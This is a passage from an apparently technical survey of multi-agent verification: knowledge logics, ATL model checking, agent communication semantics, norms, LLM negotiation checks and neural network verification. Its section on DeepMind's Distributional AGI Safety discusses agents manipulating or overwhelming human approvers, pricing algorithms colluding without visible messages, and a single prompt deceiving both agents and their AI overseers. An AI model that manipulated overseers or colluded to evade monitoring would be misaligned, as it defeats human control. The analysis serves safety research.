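The robots in the corridor also need less than common knowledge. Moses proves that agents need common knowledge of the preconditions only for actions that they must perform simultaneously. For actions in a fixed order, nested knowledge is enough, so here robot 2 has to know that robot 1 has left. Once the order is fixed, robot 1 can provide this knowledge with a single message ("I have left"). If the radio loses the message, robot 2 keeps waiting, and robot 1 can send it again. So as long as robots wait by default, a bad radio threatens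 the liveness property but not the safety property.

Even over a reliable radio, two agents can't gain common knowledge that a message has arrived if the delay varies unpredictably. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either immediately or after ε seconds, with no record of when it was sent. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. Taken literally, this means that people who shake hands on a deal never have common knowledge of it, since each may notice the handshake a moment before the other.

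Nothing important seems to be missing from the handshake. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) attributes the problem to the usual definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to gain the knowledge at the same instant. The paper instead defines common knowledge by what each party knows when its own event happens. The sender, on sending, knows that the receiver, on receiving, will know that the sender, on sending, knew, and so on. A note sent by carrier pigeon can then create common knowledge even though it takes seven or eight hours, as long as the pigeon always arrives. The new definition requires that either both events happen or neither does, so it does not help the robots with the bad radio, since one of them can send a message that the other never receives.

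### Three things called belief

The Gwendolen belief `corridor_empty` is data in the program's memory. It can be absent even when the robot has all the information needed to infer it, because the programmer may not have written the necessary rule.

In an interpreted system, an outside analyst ascribes knowledge to the agent. Nothing in the agent's memory needs to correspond to that knowledge, and Moses calls the definition "completely external". The analyst needs a set of possible runs and must decide what belongs in the agent's local state.

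The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "intentional stance" to a way of predicting behaviour. Someone who adopts it works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs in the full sense of the word. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1979 that even a thermostat may be said to have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but that ascribing beliefs is useful mainly for machines whose workings are complicated or unknown.

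These notions support different claims about a corridor robot whose neural network turns camera images into "enter" or "wait". Nobody wrote a `corridor_empty` variable that a researcher could inspect. A researcher might find a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks whether the corridor is empty, but would then have to show that the network uses this pattern to choose an action.

Ascribed knowledge depends on what the analyst puts in the local state. If the local state is the whole camera image, the robot knows whatever follows from the image. A robot with an untrained network that received the same images would know the same things, except where its different behaviour changed which runs were possible. Halpern and Moses allow any view that depends only on the agent's history, so the analyst could instead use just the network's output. Under that view, a robot that outputs "enter"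 knows that the corridor is empty exactly when it never outputs "enter" in any possible run while the corridor is occupied. This condition depends on the network, camera and surroundings together, and someone has to prove it before saying that the robot knows the corridor is empty.

The intentional stance requires the least work. "It thinks the corridor is empty" is a fair description of the network if that description predicts what the robot does next. But success in familiar conditions does not explain why the predictions should also succeed in new ones. A robot that has behaved in every test as though it wanted to avoid collisions may behave differently in fog. A defender can reply that we should expect a good description to hold in fog too, but the reasons for expecting this would have to come from the robot's training or mechanism. For a safety argument, the stance is better treated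 as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

### The problem of logical omniscience

Under the definition of Kᵢ, an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. The agent knows every fact that is true throughout the system too, including every theorem of mathematics that the model can express. A robot that stores a 600-digit number therefore knows its prime factors, even if it could never calculate them. Critics call this logical omniscience and object that no real agent has it. The objection is especially strong for neural networks, because a network may fail to detect a person in the corridor even when the image contains enough information to show that someone is there.

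Halpern and Moses accept that their notion of knowledge measures the information available to an agent, regardless of its computing power. They defend using it to prove that something is impossible, because if an agent that draws every possible conclusion still cannot act correctly, no real agent can. Their theorem about unreliable messages does not assume that agents draw every possible conclusion. It holds for any definition on which an agent's knowledge depends only on its history and includes only true facts, so it covers definitions that take computing power into account.

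That defence does not help someone who wants to show that a robot *will* act correctly, so other logicians have changed the definition. Fagin and Halpern, for example, proposed in the 1980s that an agent explicitly believes only those consequences that it is aware of, and later work counts only what the agent's own algorithm can compute. To use these definitions, an engineer must also specify what the agent is aware of or which algorithm it uses. Moses makes a similar point about design, that an engineer must both get the information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it. When a model checker reports that a robot "knows" the corridor is empty, it has confirmed only that the robot has this information.

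### What a coalition can enforce

A robot may know that a corridor is empty and still be unable to use it, if another robot can always get in first. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, describes what agents can bring about. Its main operator is written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents, called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ means that the agents in A have a joint strategy that keeps φ true forever, whatever all the other agents do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ means that they can make φ true eventually, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) means that they can make ψ true eventually and keep φ true until then.

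To evaluate these formulas for the corridor, we drop the rule about entering and let both robots choose an action at every step. A waiting robot can enter or keep waiting, and a robot inside can leave or stay. If both are inside, they block each other permanently.

| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) | True | Robot 1 can refuse to enter |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇passed₁ | False | Robot 2 can enter immediately and stay there |
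| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩◇passed₁ | True | Robot 2 can wait while robot 1 crosses |
| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩(¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) U (passed₁ ∧ passed₂)) | True | They can cross one at a time |

Robot 1 can guarantee safety alone, but it needs robot 2's cooperation to get through. No improvement to robot 1's program will change that, so the engineer has to constrain robot 2 as well. The operator is designed for the worst case, so a formula is true only if the coalition has a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. The formula can be true even if the robots' actual programs don't follow that strategy.

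It is harder to determine what agents can bring about when they cannot see the whole state. Suppose one of two parallel corridors is always blocked, and robot 1 cannot see which. In each case some choice gets it through, but the cases look the same to the robot, so it has to make the same choice in both. A strategy that makes the same choice in states the agent cannot tell apart is called uniform. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, point out that without uniformity an agent can succeed by guessing, which is not what people usually mean by an ability. The plan generator in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* accepts a formula even when the required actions differ between such states, so its plans may depend on a lucky guess.

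Memory also affects what the robot can do. A memoryless robot that finds the left corridor blocked and backs out is in the same local state as before, so it chooses left again. A robot with perfect recall can use everything it has observed so far and try the right corridor instead.

### What MCMAS does

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for formulas that combine time, knowledge and strategic ability (ATL). The engineer describes each agent in a language based on interpreted systems, listing its variables, its actions, a protocol that gives the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for how the variables change. The file also contains the initial states, the definitions of basic facts and the formulas to check.

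The checker works from the inside of a formula outwards, computing the set of reachable states in which each part is true. For Kᵢφ, it finds the states where φ is false, adds every state that agent i cannot tell apart from one of them, and returns the other reachable states. This calculation left two of the eight corridor states above. For common knowledge, it keeps adding states that some member of the group cannot tell apart from one already found, until none are left.

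To check the ATL operators, MCMAS uses a procedure that finds the states from which a coalition has a joint action that leads into a target set, whatever the other agents do. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ, it starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly discards those from which the coalition cannot guarantee staying in the set. For "until", it works backwards from the goal. The formula is true of the system if every initial state is in the final set. This method allows strategies that are not uniform. To check uniform strategies, MCMAS derives a separate model for each way of fixing one action per local state, and looks for a model in which the formula is true.

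MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests, instead of listing the states one by one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, report that such checkers can handle around 10¹⁵ states and more. That is far more than in AJPF's satellite examples, but MCMAS checks a model, which is easier than checking the agent's own code as AJPF does.

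### When no algorithm can decide

With perfect information, where every agent sees the whole state, checking an ATL formula is PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. But the number of transitions, and so the running time, can grow exponentially with the number of robots.

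The problem is still decidable when agents have imperfect information and no memory, because a finite model allows only finitely many uniform strategies. The number can be large, however. A robot with 20 local states and two actions available in each has 2²⁰ uniform strategies, about a million.

With imperfect information and perfect recall, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. For over a decade, researchers cited this result based on a private communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea then proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They convert any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game between three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts.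 Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, so none can decide whether the two agents have a winning strategy.

The construction depends on what each agent cannot see. Agent 3's choices determine whether a play of the game represents a cell of the machine's tape or the gap between two cells. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from the next cell. Because an agent must act the same way in situations that look the same to it, a move at one cell forces a matching move at the gap, which forces another at the next cell. To avoid the error state, agents 1 and 2 must reproduce the machine's computation step by step. Dima and Ţiplea note that the strategies are easy to compute, so they attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' imperfect information.

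The result does not rule out verifying a particular pair of robots, and algorithms exist for some restricted classes of system. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that one exists for hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Two robots with cameras at opposite ends of a corridor do not meet this condition. A more practical compromise is to give each robot a limited memory and include it in the local state, which makes the number of strategies finite again.

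### Any number of robots

A proof about a system of ten robots does not cover a system of eleven. A warehouse operator may want a guarantee for a fleet of any size, which means checking infinitely many systems. No algorithm can do this in general, but some classes of system have a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size settles the question for every larger one.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio found a class of systems in which the cutoff is easy to calculate. Every agent is a copy of one template, and at each step either a single agent acts alone or all of them perform a shared action. Formulas can refer to time and knowledge but cannot use the operator "at the next step", which would make it possible to count the agents. The cutoff is then the number of different agents that the formula mentions, because runs of the large and small systems can be converted into each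 other. If you delete the unmentioned agents from a run of a large system, you get a run of the small system. Conversely, a run of the small system can be extended to a large one by having each extra agent copy agent 1.

Their example has robots moving along separate tracks, with position sensors that may be wrong by one place. Each robot should stop inside a goal region. One property is that a stopped robot knows every other robot is in the region too. This property refers to two robots, so checking a system of two is enough, and the check took less than 0.1 seconds. Without the cutoff, MCMAS failed to build a model of 90 robots within an hour. A stronger property, that a stopped robot knows the others have also stopped, is false because their sensors may give different readings.

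The corridor is not in this class. If one robot could enter, another could copy it, and both would be inside. The model must include something that the robots interact with one at a time, such as a lock, to keep more than one robot from being in the corridor at once.

Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* reviews later results that allow this. When agents can also communicate one-to-one with their environment, a cutoff can be computed if the environment would never block an agent that was alone in the system. The corridor lock seems to qualify, because a robot alone in the building would always find the lock free. The fastest procedure also requires that each exchange be possible in only one configuration of the environment, but a slower procedure removes this condition. If all the agents act in step, a cutoff can always be found. Other extensions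 cover fleets in which robots have different roles.

A cutoff may not exist when the number of times a system can repeat a cycle depends on the number of agents. Suppose a robot needs a permit for each lap of a track, and each robot can issue one permit before shutting down for good. With n robots, robot 1 can complete at most n − 1 laps, so "Robot 1 never completes more than four laps" is true for five robots and false for six. With a limit of five laps, the property first fails at seven robots, and the pattern continues for higher limits, so no single fleet size can serve as a cutoff for all such properties.

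Kouvaros regards most systems of this kind as impractical, and cites strong empirical evidence that real systems have cutoffs. Even so, an engineer who has checked fleets of up to ten robots cannot assume that nothing changes at eleven without showing that the system belongs to a class with a proven cutoff.

A cutoff also normally assumes that the fleet stays the same size throughout a run. *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) described verification of systems that agents can join or leave as still out of reach. Kouvaros and colleagues published a method for it the following year, although Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* calls the resulting tool experimental. Related methods calculate the highest proportion of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate. All of this work assumes that agents run symbolic programs, so agents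 that contain neural networks need different methods.

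## Messages, norms and institutions

AJPF runs an agent's own code, and MCMAS needs a description of the agent's states and actions. The operator of a warehouse that admits robots from several manufacturers may have neither, because the manufacturers keep their programs secret. The operator can still watch what each robot does and read its messages. Which properties the operator can check depends on what the messages mean, and the value of these checks for safety depends on what happens to a robot that breaks a rule.

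### Messages defined by belief

An agent communication language sorts messages into types such as "inform", "request" and "promise". The idea comes from speech act theory, which treats saying something as a kind of action. The best-known standard comes from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities. Under the definitions in FIPA (2002), agent i may inform agent j that φ only if

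Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j has a firm belief about whether φ is true, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being certain. So the sender must believe what it says, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on φ. Whether the receiver then believes φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

If robot 2 informs robot 1 that it has left the corridor, robot 2 complies with the standard only if it believes this. FIPA (2000), an earlier draft, makes these definitions binding on any agent that uses the message type. But neither robot 1 nor the warehouse operator can see what robot 2 believes. The standard assumes that senders are sincere. A footnote excludes agents that have a reason to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information.

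Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls a language's semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. FIPA's semantics fails this test even if the observer has the agent's source code. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explains that a rule such as "the sender believes φ" is a specification for the sender's program, so checking it should be ordinary program verification. But FIPA's beliefs and intentions belong to a logic of mental states, and nobody knows how to attribute such states to an arbitrary program.

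BDI programs are an exception, since they store their beliefs as data. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* adds communication to the exact rules for running AgentSpeak programs, so messages between agents written in that language have a definite meaning. Wooldridge wanted a definition for programs of any kind, so he replaced belief with knowledge as defined in interpreted systems. In his language, an agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ, and may ask whether φ only if it knows neither φ nor ¬φ.

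This makes compliance a mathematical question, but the verifier needs the programs of all the agents, because knowledge depends on which runs are possible. The rule is also stricter than sincerity. A robot with a jammed range finder that reports an empty corridor is sincere by FIPA's standard, but it breaks Wooldridge's rule because the report is false. The language, which Wooldridge presents as a proof of concept, also requires the sender to wait until the receiver has taken each message, which assumes away the bad radio of the previous section.

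### Messages defined by commitment

Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not they meant to. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, uses this example to argue that communication is public and that its meaning should not depend on private states. He defines messages by the commitments they create. A commitment has the form

C(x, y, G, p)

where x owes it to y that p is true, within a group G whose rules both have joined.

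When robot 2 informs robot 1 that it has left the corridor, it commits to the statement being true and to believing it. It also commits to the group that it is in a position to know such things. An observer who reads the messages can track which commitments each robot has made and to whom. If a camera shows robot 2 still in the corridor, the operator can record a violation without inspecting the robot's code.

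In Singh's definition, a robot that promises p is committed to p eventually becoming true. This is a liveness property, so a robot that promises to leave the corridor can stay there all day without provably breaking its promise. To detect a violation, an operator has to ask for a promise with a deadline.

Singh's main concession is to leave out sincerity. He accepts that agents in an open system, where members come from different designers and serve different interests, cannot safely determine whether another agent believes what it says. The ledger therefore treats a lie and an honest mistake alike. It also cannot catch some false statements at all. If robot 2 falsely claims that its battery is low in order to go first, no camera will show otherwise. Scoring agents by reputation does not remove the problem, because someone has to detect a lie before lowering the liar's score. *Liar Detection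 within Agent Communications* (Muller and Vercouter, 2004) points out that most work on reputation takes this step for granted.

For a fleet with one owner, Wooldridge's approach is stronger because a proof covers messages that nobody has sent yet. When the programs are secret, commitments are a better basis for verification. But commitments don't show what an agent will do next, and Singh notes that an agent can in principle break any of them.

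### Norms, roles and institutions

A commitment binds the agent that made it, while a norm is a rule that binds every agent in a certain role. Norms may require, permit or forbid actions, as in "a robot must not enter the corridor while another is inside". A role is a position an agent takes on, together with the norms attached to it. The warehouse might have carriers, which use the corridor, and a controller, which can close it. A sanction is a consequence the system sets for breaking a norm, such as a fine or a ban.

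An electronic institution is a software environment that enforces such rules. Its designers specify the roles, the messages each role may send and the order of those messages. The classic example is a computer version of a Spanish fish auction. Buyers can use agents of any design because the institution forwards only bids that its rules allow.

The rules themselves can be faulty. Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004) found that published interaction protocols tended to be ambiguous and incomplete, and had not been verified against the meanings of their messages. Their case study was the contract net, a simple protocol in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it and the manager awards it.

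### Locks and fines

The operator could fit each end of the corridor with a gate that stays shut while a robot is inside. This makes the violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. Or the operator could leave the corridor open, install a camera and fine any robot that enters when it shouldn't. Under this approach, called enforcement, agents can still break the norm, but the system detects and punishes violations.

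With gates, the safety proof no longer depends on the robots. If the gate controller counts as a third agent, then

⟨⟨gate⟩⟩□¬(in₁ ∧ in₂)

is true, so the controller can keep the two robots apart whatever they do. The operator has to trust only the gates, their sensors and their software, which the operator can inspect. Liveness still depends on the robots, since one that breaks down inside keeps both gates shut. A gate also applies its rule without exceptions, even to a robot that is bringing a fire extinguisher.

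With a camera and fines, the operator can prove less. If the camera sees every violation, a model checker could establish that each one leads to a fine:

□((in₁ ∧ in₂) → ◇fined)

This formula is true even of a system in which robots collide every day and are penalised for it. A more useful result is that if both robots follow the norm, and each looks and enters in a single step, they are never inside the corridor together. One robot's compliance is not enough, because robot 1 can properly enter an empty corridor and robot 2 can then drive in after it.

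To conclude that the robots *will* comply, the operator needs an assumption about how they respond to fines. Suppose that stopping to check the corridor takes a robot 3 seconds, the fine is a one-minute wait, and the camera catches one offence in 25. Skipping the check then leads to an average wait of 60/25 = 2.4 seconds. Leaving aside the risk of a collision, a robot that minimises its travel time will skip the check. If the camera catches one offence in 15, the average wait rises to 4 seconds and the same robot will stop to check.

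This calculation assumes that the robot weighs fines. A BDI program with no plan or goal that mentions fines will carry on as before, and so may a neural network that never encountered them in training. A fine might still annoy the robot's owner into reprogramming it, but only after the violation. The case for a gate is much stronger for irreversible harms.

### Checking negotiations between language models

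LLM agents have revived these questions because companies now connect agents they did not build. Two common standards are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. These protocols specify how messages travel but don't ensure that a negotiation follows sensible rules.

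Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, add such rules to A2A. They write a negotiation protocol as message formats and conditions, for example that turn numbers go up by one and that nobody changes the deadline. A program between the two agents checks each message before delivery. If a message breaks a hard rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error, which is regimentation. If a message is legal but suspicious, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it with a warning.

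In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Splitting both goods evenly gives a total of 300 points, but giving each agent all of the good it valued more gives 400, so an even split is 75% efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models, both far behind the best models of 2026. Each model negotiated only with a copy of itself.

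| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: deals | Efficiency of deals (SD) | Llama 4 Scout: deals | Efficiency of deals (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% (10.2) | 93.3% | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Protocol, no checks | 100% | 75.8% (15.2) | 100% | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Protocol with checks | 100% | 78.2% (8.3) | 100% | 82.8% (5.8) |

The protocol, not the checks, produced the gain in completed deals. The gain was also smaller than it looks, because Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that in two of them the agents had agreed but the software had missed it. The checks hardly changed average efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made the results less variable for both models. The drop in variability is large for the smaller model, but for Llama 4 Scout the standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, which could easily be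 chance with 30 trials.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can gain by misstating its value. The agent that valued the item most, at 90, won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, whereas Llama 3.1 did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. They conclude that an auction's guarantee of honesty does not automatically apply to language models.

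That is right, but the theorem guarantees only that honesty is never a worse choice, not that bidders will choose it. The inaccurate bids were probably harmless too. The other bidders valued the item at 40 and 65, so if they bid roughly those amounts, a bid of 75 wins at the same price as a bid of 90. The auction ran only with the checks switched on, so it does not show whether the checks made a difference. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

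Message checks of this kind can establish that every delivered message obeys the written rules. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that these checks cannot catch an agent that manipulates another through well-formed messages.

### Formal dialogue verification

In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, a paper for the AAMAS 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) observe that language models contradict themselves and drop earlier commitments. They also note that the models contain no explicit record of beliefs or commitments for a verifier to examine, so they propose verifying the content of the dialogue, which is available.

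A verification agent either questions the model or watches its conversation with a person. It treats the dialogue as a sequence of three kinds of move: opening a topic, asserting a conclusion with its supporting reasons, and closing. A translation function turns each assertion into a logical rule. The verifier then combines the rules of the protocol (Σ_P), the translated dialogue (Σ_D) and the required properties (Σ_V), and checks that no contradiction (⊥) follows:

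Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

In the paper's example, the model asserts that p implies q and later that q implies r. If the required properties forbid r from following from p, the check fails. In the corridor example, the model might say that a green light means the corridor is empty, and later that a robot may enter whenever the corridor is empty. Each statement sounds reasonable, but together they let a robot enter based on the light alone, which the operator may have forbidden. The contradiction does not show whether the model broke the protocol, contradicted itself or violated a required property, or whether the property itself is a bad one.

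The proposal has not been tested experimentally. Its hardest component is the function that translates real conversation into logic, and Nieves and colleagues list doing this reliably as an open challenge. If another language model does the translating, any mistakes it makes will carry over into the proof. The check also covers only one finished dialogue, whereas the paper argues for formal methods on the grounds that they give guarantees about all possible behaviour. Nieves and colleagues suggest exploring every way a dialogue could continue in future research. A model that lies consistently would also pass the check, as it would under Singh's semantics whenever nobody can verify the facts.

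Still, the paper identifies a real need, because a commitment ledger works only if someone can tell which commitments a message creates. This is easy for a message labelled "promise" but hard for a paragraph of English. Another approach, covered in a later section, is to verify the orchestration layer around the models.

### General intelligence from many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the largest proposal to govern agents through institutions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model whose developer can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might instead arise first from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a patchwork AGI.

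One example is a financial report. One agent plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. The argument that this will happen on a large scale is mainly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, which standards such as MCP and A2A make easy to combine. General ability could then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. It might go unnoticed because nobody would have set out to build it.

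To prevent harm, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in controlled markets that are separated from the open internet, with monitored channels between the two. In addition to the market's own rules, they propose minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring with human overseers, and outside regulation, including liability law and insurance. They describe some mechanisms in enough detail for an engineer to start building them, but for others they give only the aim.

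| Mechanism | What the proposal describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A cryptographic key for each agent, registered to a legal owner | How to track agents that copy themselves or create others |
| Audit | A permanent log whose entries are chained together to expose tampering | How to trace a harm through many agents' decisions |
| Deposits | Money that an agent loses if an AI overseer finds malice or negligence | How the overseer decides |
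| Charges for harm | A fee for adding redundant data to a shared database | How to tell waste from useful repetition |
| Reputation | Scores that reflect past conduct and resist manipulation | How to calculate them |
| Circuit breakers | Automatic slowdowns or halts when activity surges | The thresholds |
| Detecting AGI | A search for tightly connected groups of agents whose abilities jump | A tested method |

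Even the better-described mechanisms are designs with no experiments or proofs to support them, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures have yet to be developed. The monitored channels and access controls work like the corridor's gates, while deposits, fees and reputation work like its fines and so depend on agents, or their owners, responding to incentives.

The hypothesis is also open to dispute. Tomašev and colleagues support it partly by citing the limits of single models. For example, most models measured in 2025 could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it more likely that general ability will appear first in a single model. The economic argument still holds, because specialists may stay cheaper. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, large numbers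 of interacting agents will need rules.

A more practical objection is that agents already work on the open internet, where their customers are. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a market's value comes from its effects on the real world, and that every channel to the outside can also let harm out. They propose having people approve important actions, but concede that agents could overwhelm or manipulate those people. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety.

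Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see the interactions between agents but not the reasoning inside a model. This is the idea behind Singh's ledger, and it has the same weakness. The paper cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, so a complete log of their messages would show nothing wrong.

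The plan also relies on several imperfect defences failing for different reasons, so that one catches what another misses. Yet Tomašev and colleagues expect that many agents may be copies of one underlying model, which they count as an advantage for coordination. The AI judges and overseers could easily be copies too. A prompt that deceives one agent might then also deceive its trading partners and the judge that decides whether to take their deposits, just as one faulty scanner could mislead both the Safe-ROS robot and its safety monitor.

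## What can be proved about a neural network

AJPF can prove that a robot never enters the corridor unless it believes `corridor_empty`. If a neural network derives that belief from camera images, someone also has to verify the network. The standard problem is to prove that the network's output meets a condition Q for every input in a set X.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that verifiers usually check whether X contains an input that makes Q false. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

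The most widely studied property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified image x₀ if it gives the same class to every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than a small number ε. With ordinary digital images, ε = 1/255 lets each value go up or down by one step of brightness. Even a 28 × 28 grey image then has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, so nobody can test them all.

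### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

A ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. Once an engineer fixes which ReLUs are on, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of them can never occur.

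In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. Reluplex split a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it had to. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, the same paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by converting a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

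One way to convert the formula is to write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 when the clause above is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit per clause can output 1 minus their sum, which equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

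This result concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers, includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them in 2026. Ladner and colleagues note that the original checks of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, made by applying ten properties to 45 networks. In 2026 three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per instance.

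### Bound propagation

Most of the progress came from computing guaranteed bounds on the output instead of going through the patterns. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ and x₂ are the positions of two robots in a corridor of length 1, then y is the distance between them. It can never exceed 1, so the property y ≤ 1.5 is true. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tries to prove it one layer at a time:

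1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound is correct but too loose, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. It therefore allows both to output 1 at once, even though one of them is always off.

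Splitting the problem into two cases restores the missing information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Compute bounds for the current region. If they prove the property, the region is finished.
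2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If there is one, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing one ReLU as on or off.
4. Repeat for each part until every region is finished or time runs out.

If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the search in step 2 could try x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, find that y = 1, and stop, having disproved the property. Proving a true property takes longer because the verifier has to check every region, and each round of splitting can double the number of regions.

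Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. A method called CROWN keeps each bound as a linear function of the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. If a ReLU's input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the ReLU's graph lies on or below the straight line between its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so each ReLU is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

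y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and CROWN proves the property without splitting. Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest result. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch-and-bound. It builds each split into the bounds, which lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle many thousands of regions at once.

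Memory limits this approach in practice. Vorobyov and Ilyushin checked a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs. Its weights took about 4 GB, but the check needed almost 27 GB. Dividing the calculation between two GPUs halved this. But in deeper networks, their method had to use plain intervals for some layers, and on a six-layer network the bounds moved by more than 700. Another method, which divided only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by just 34–39%.

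### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

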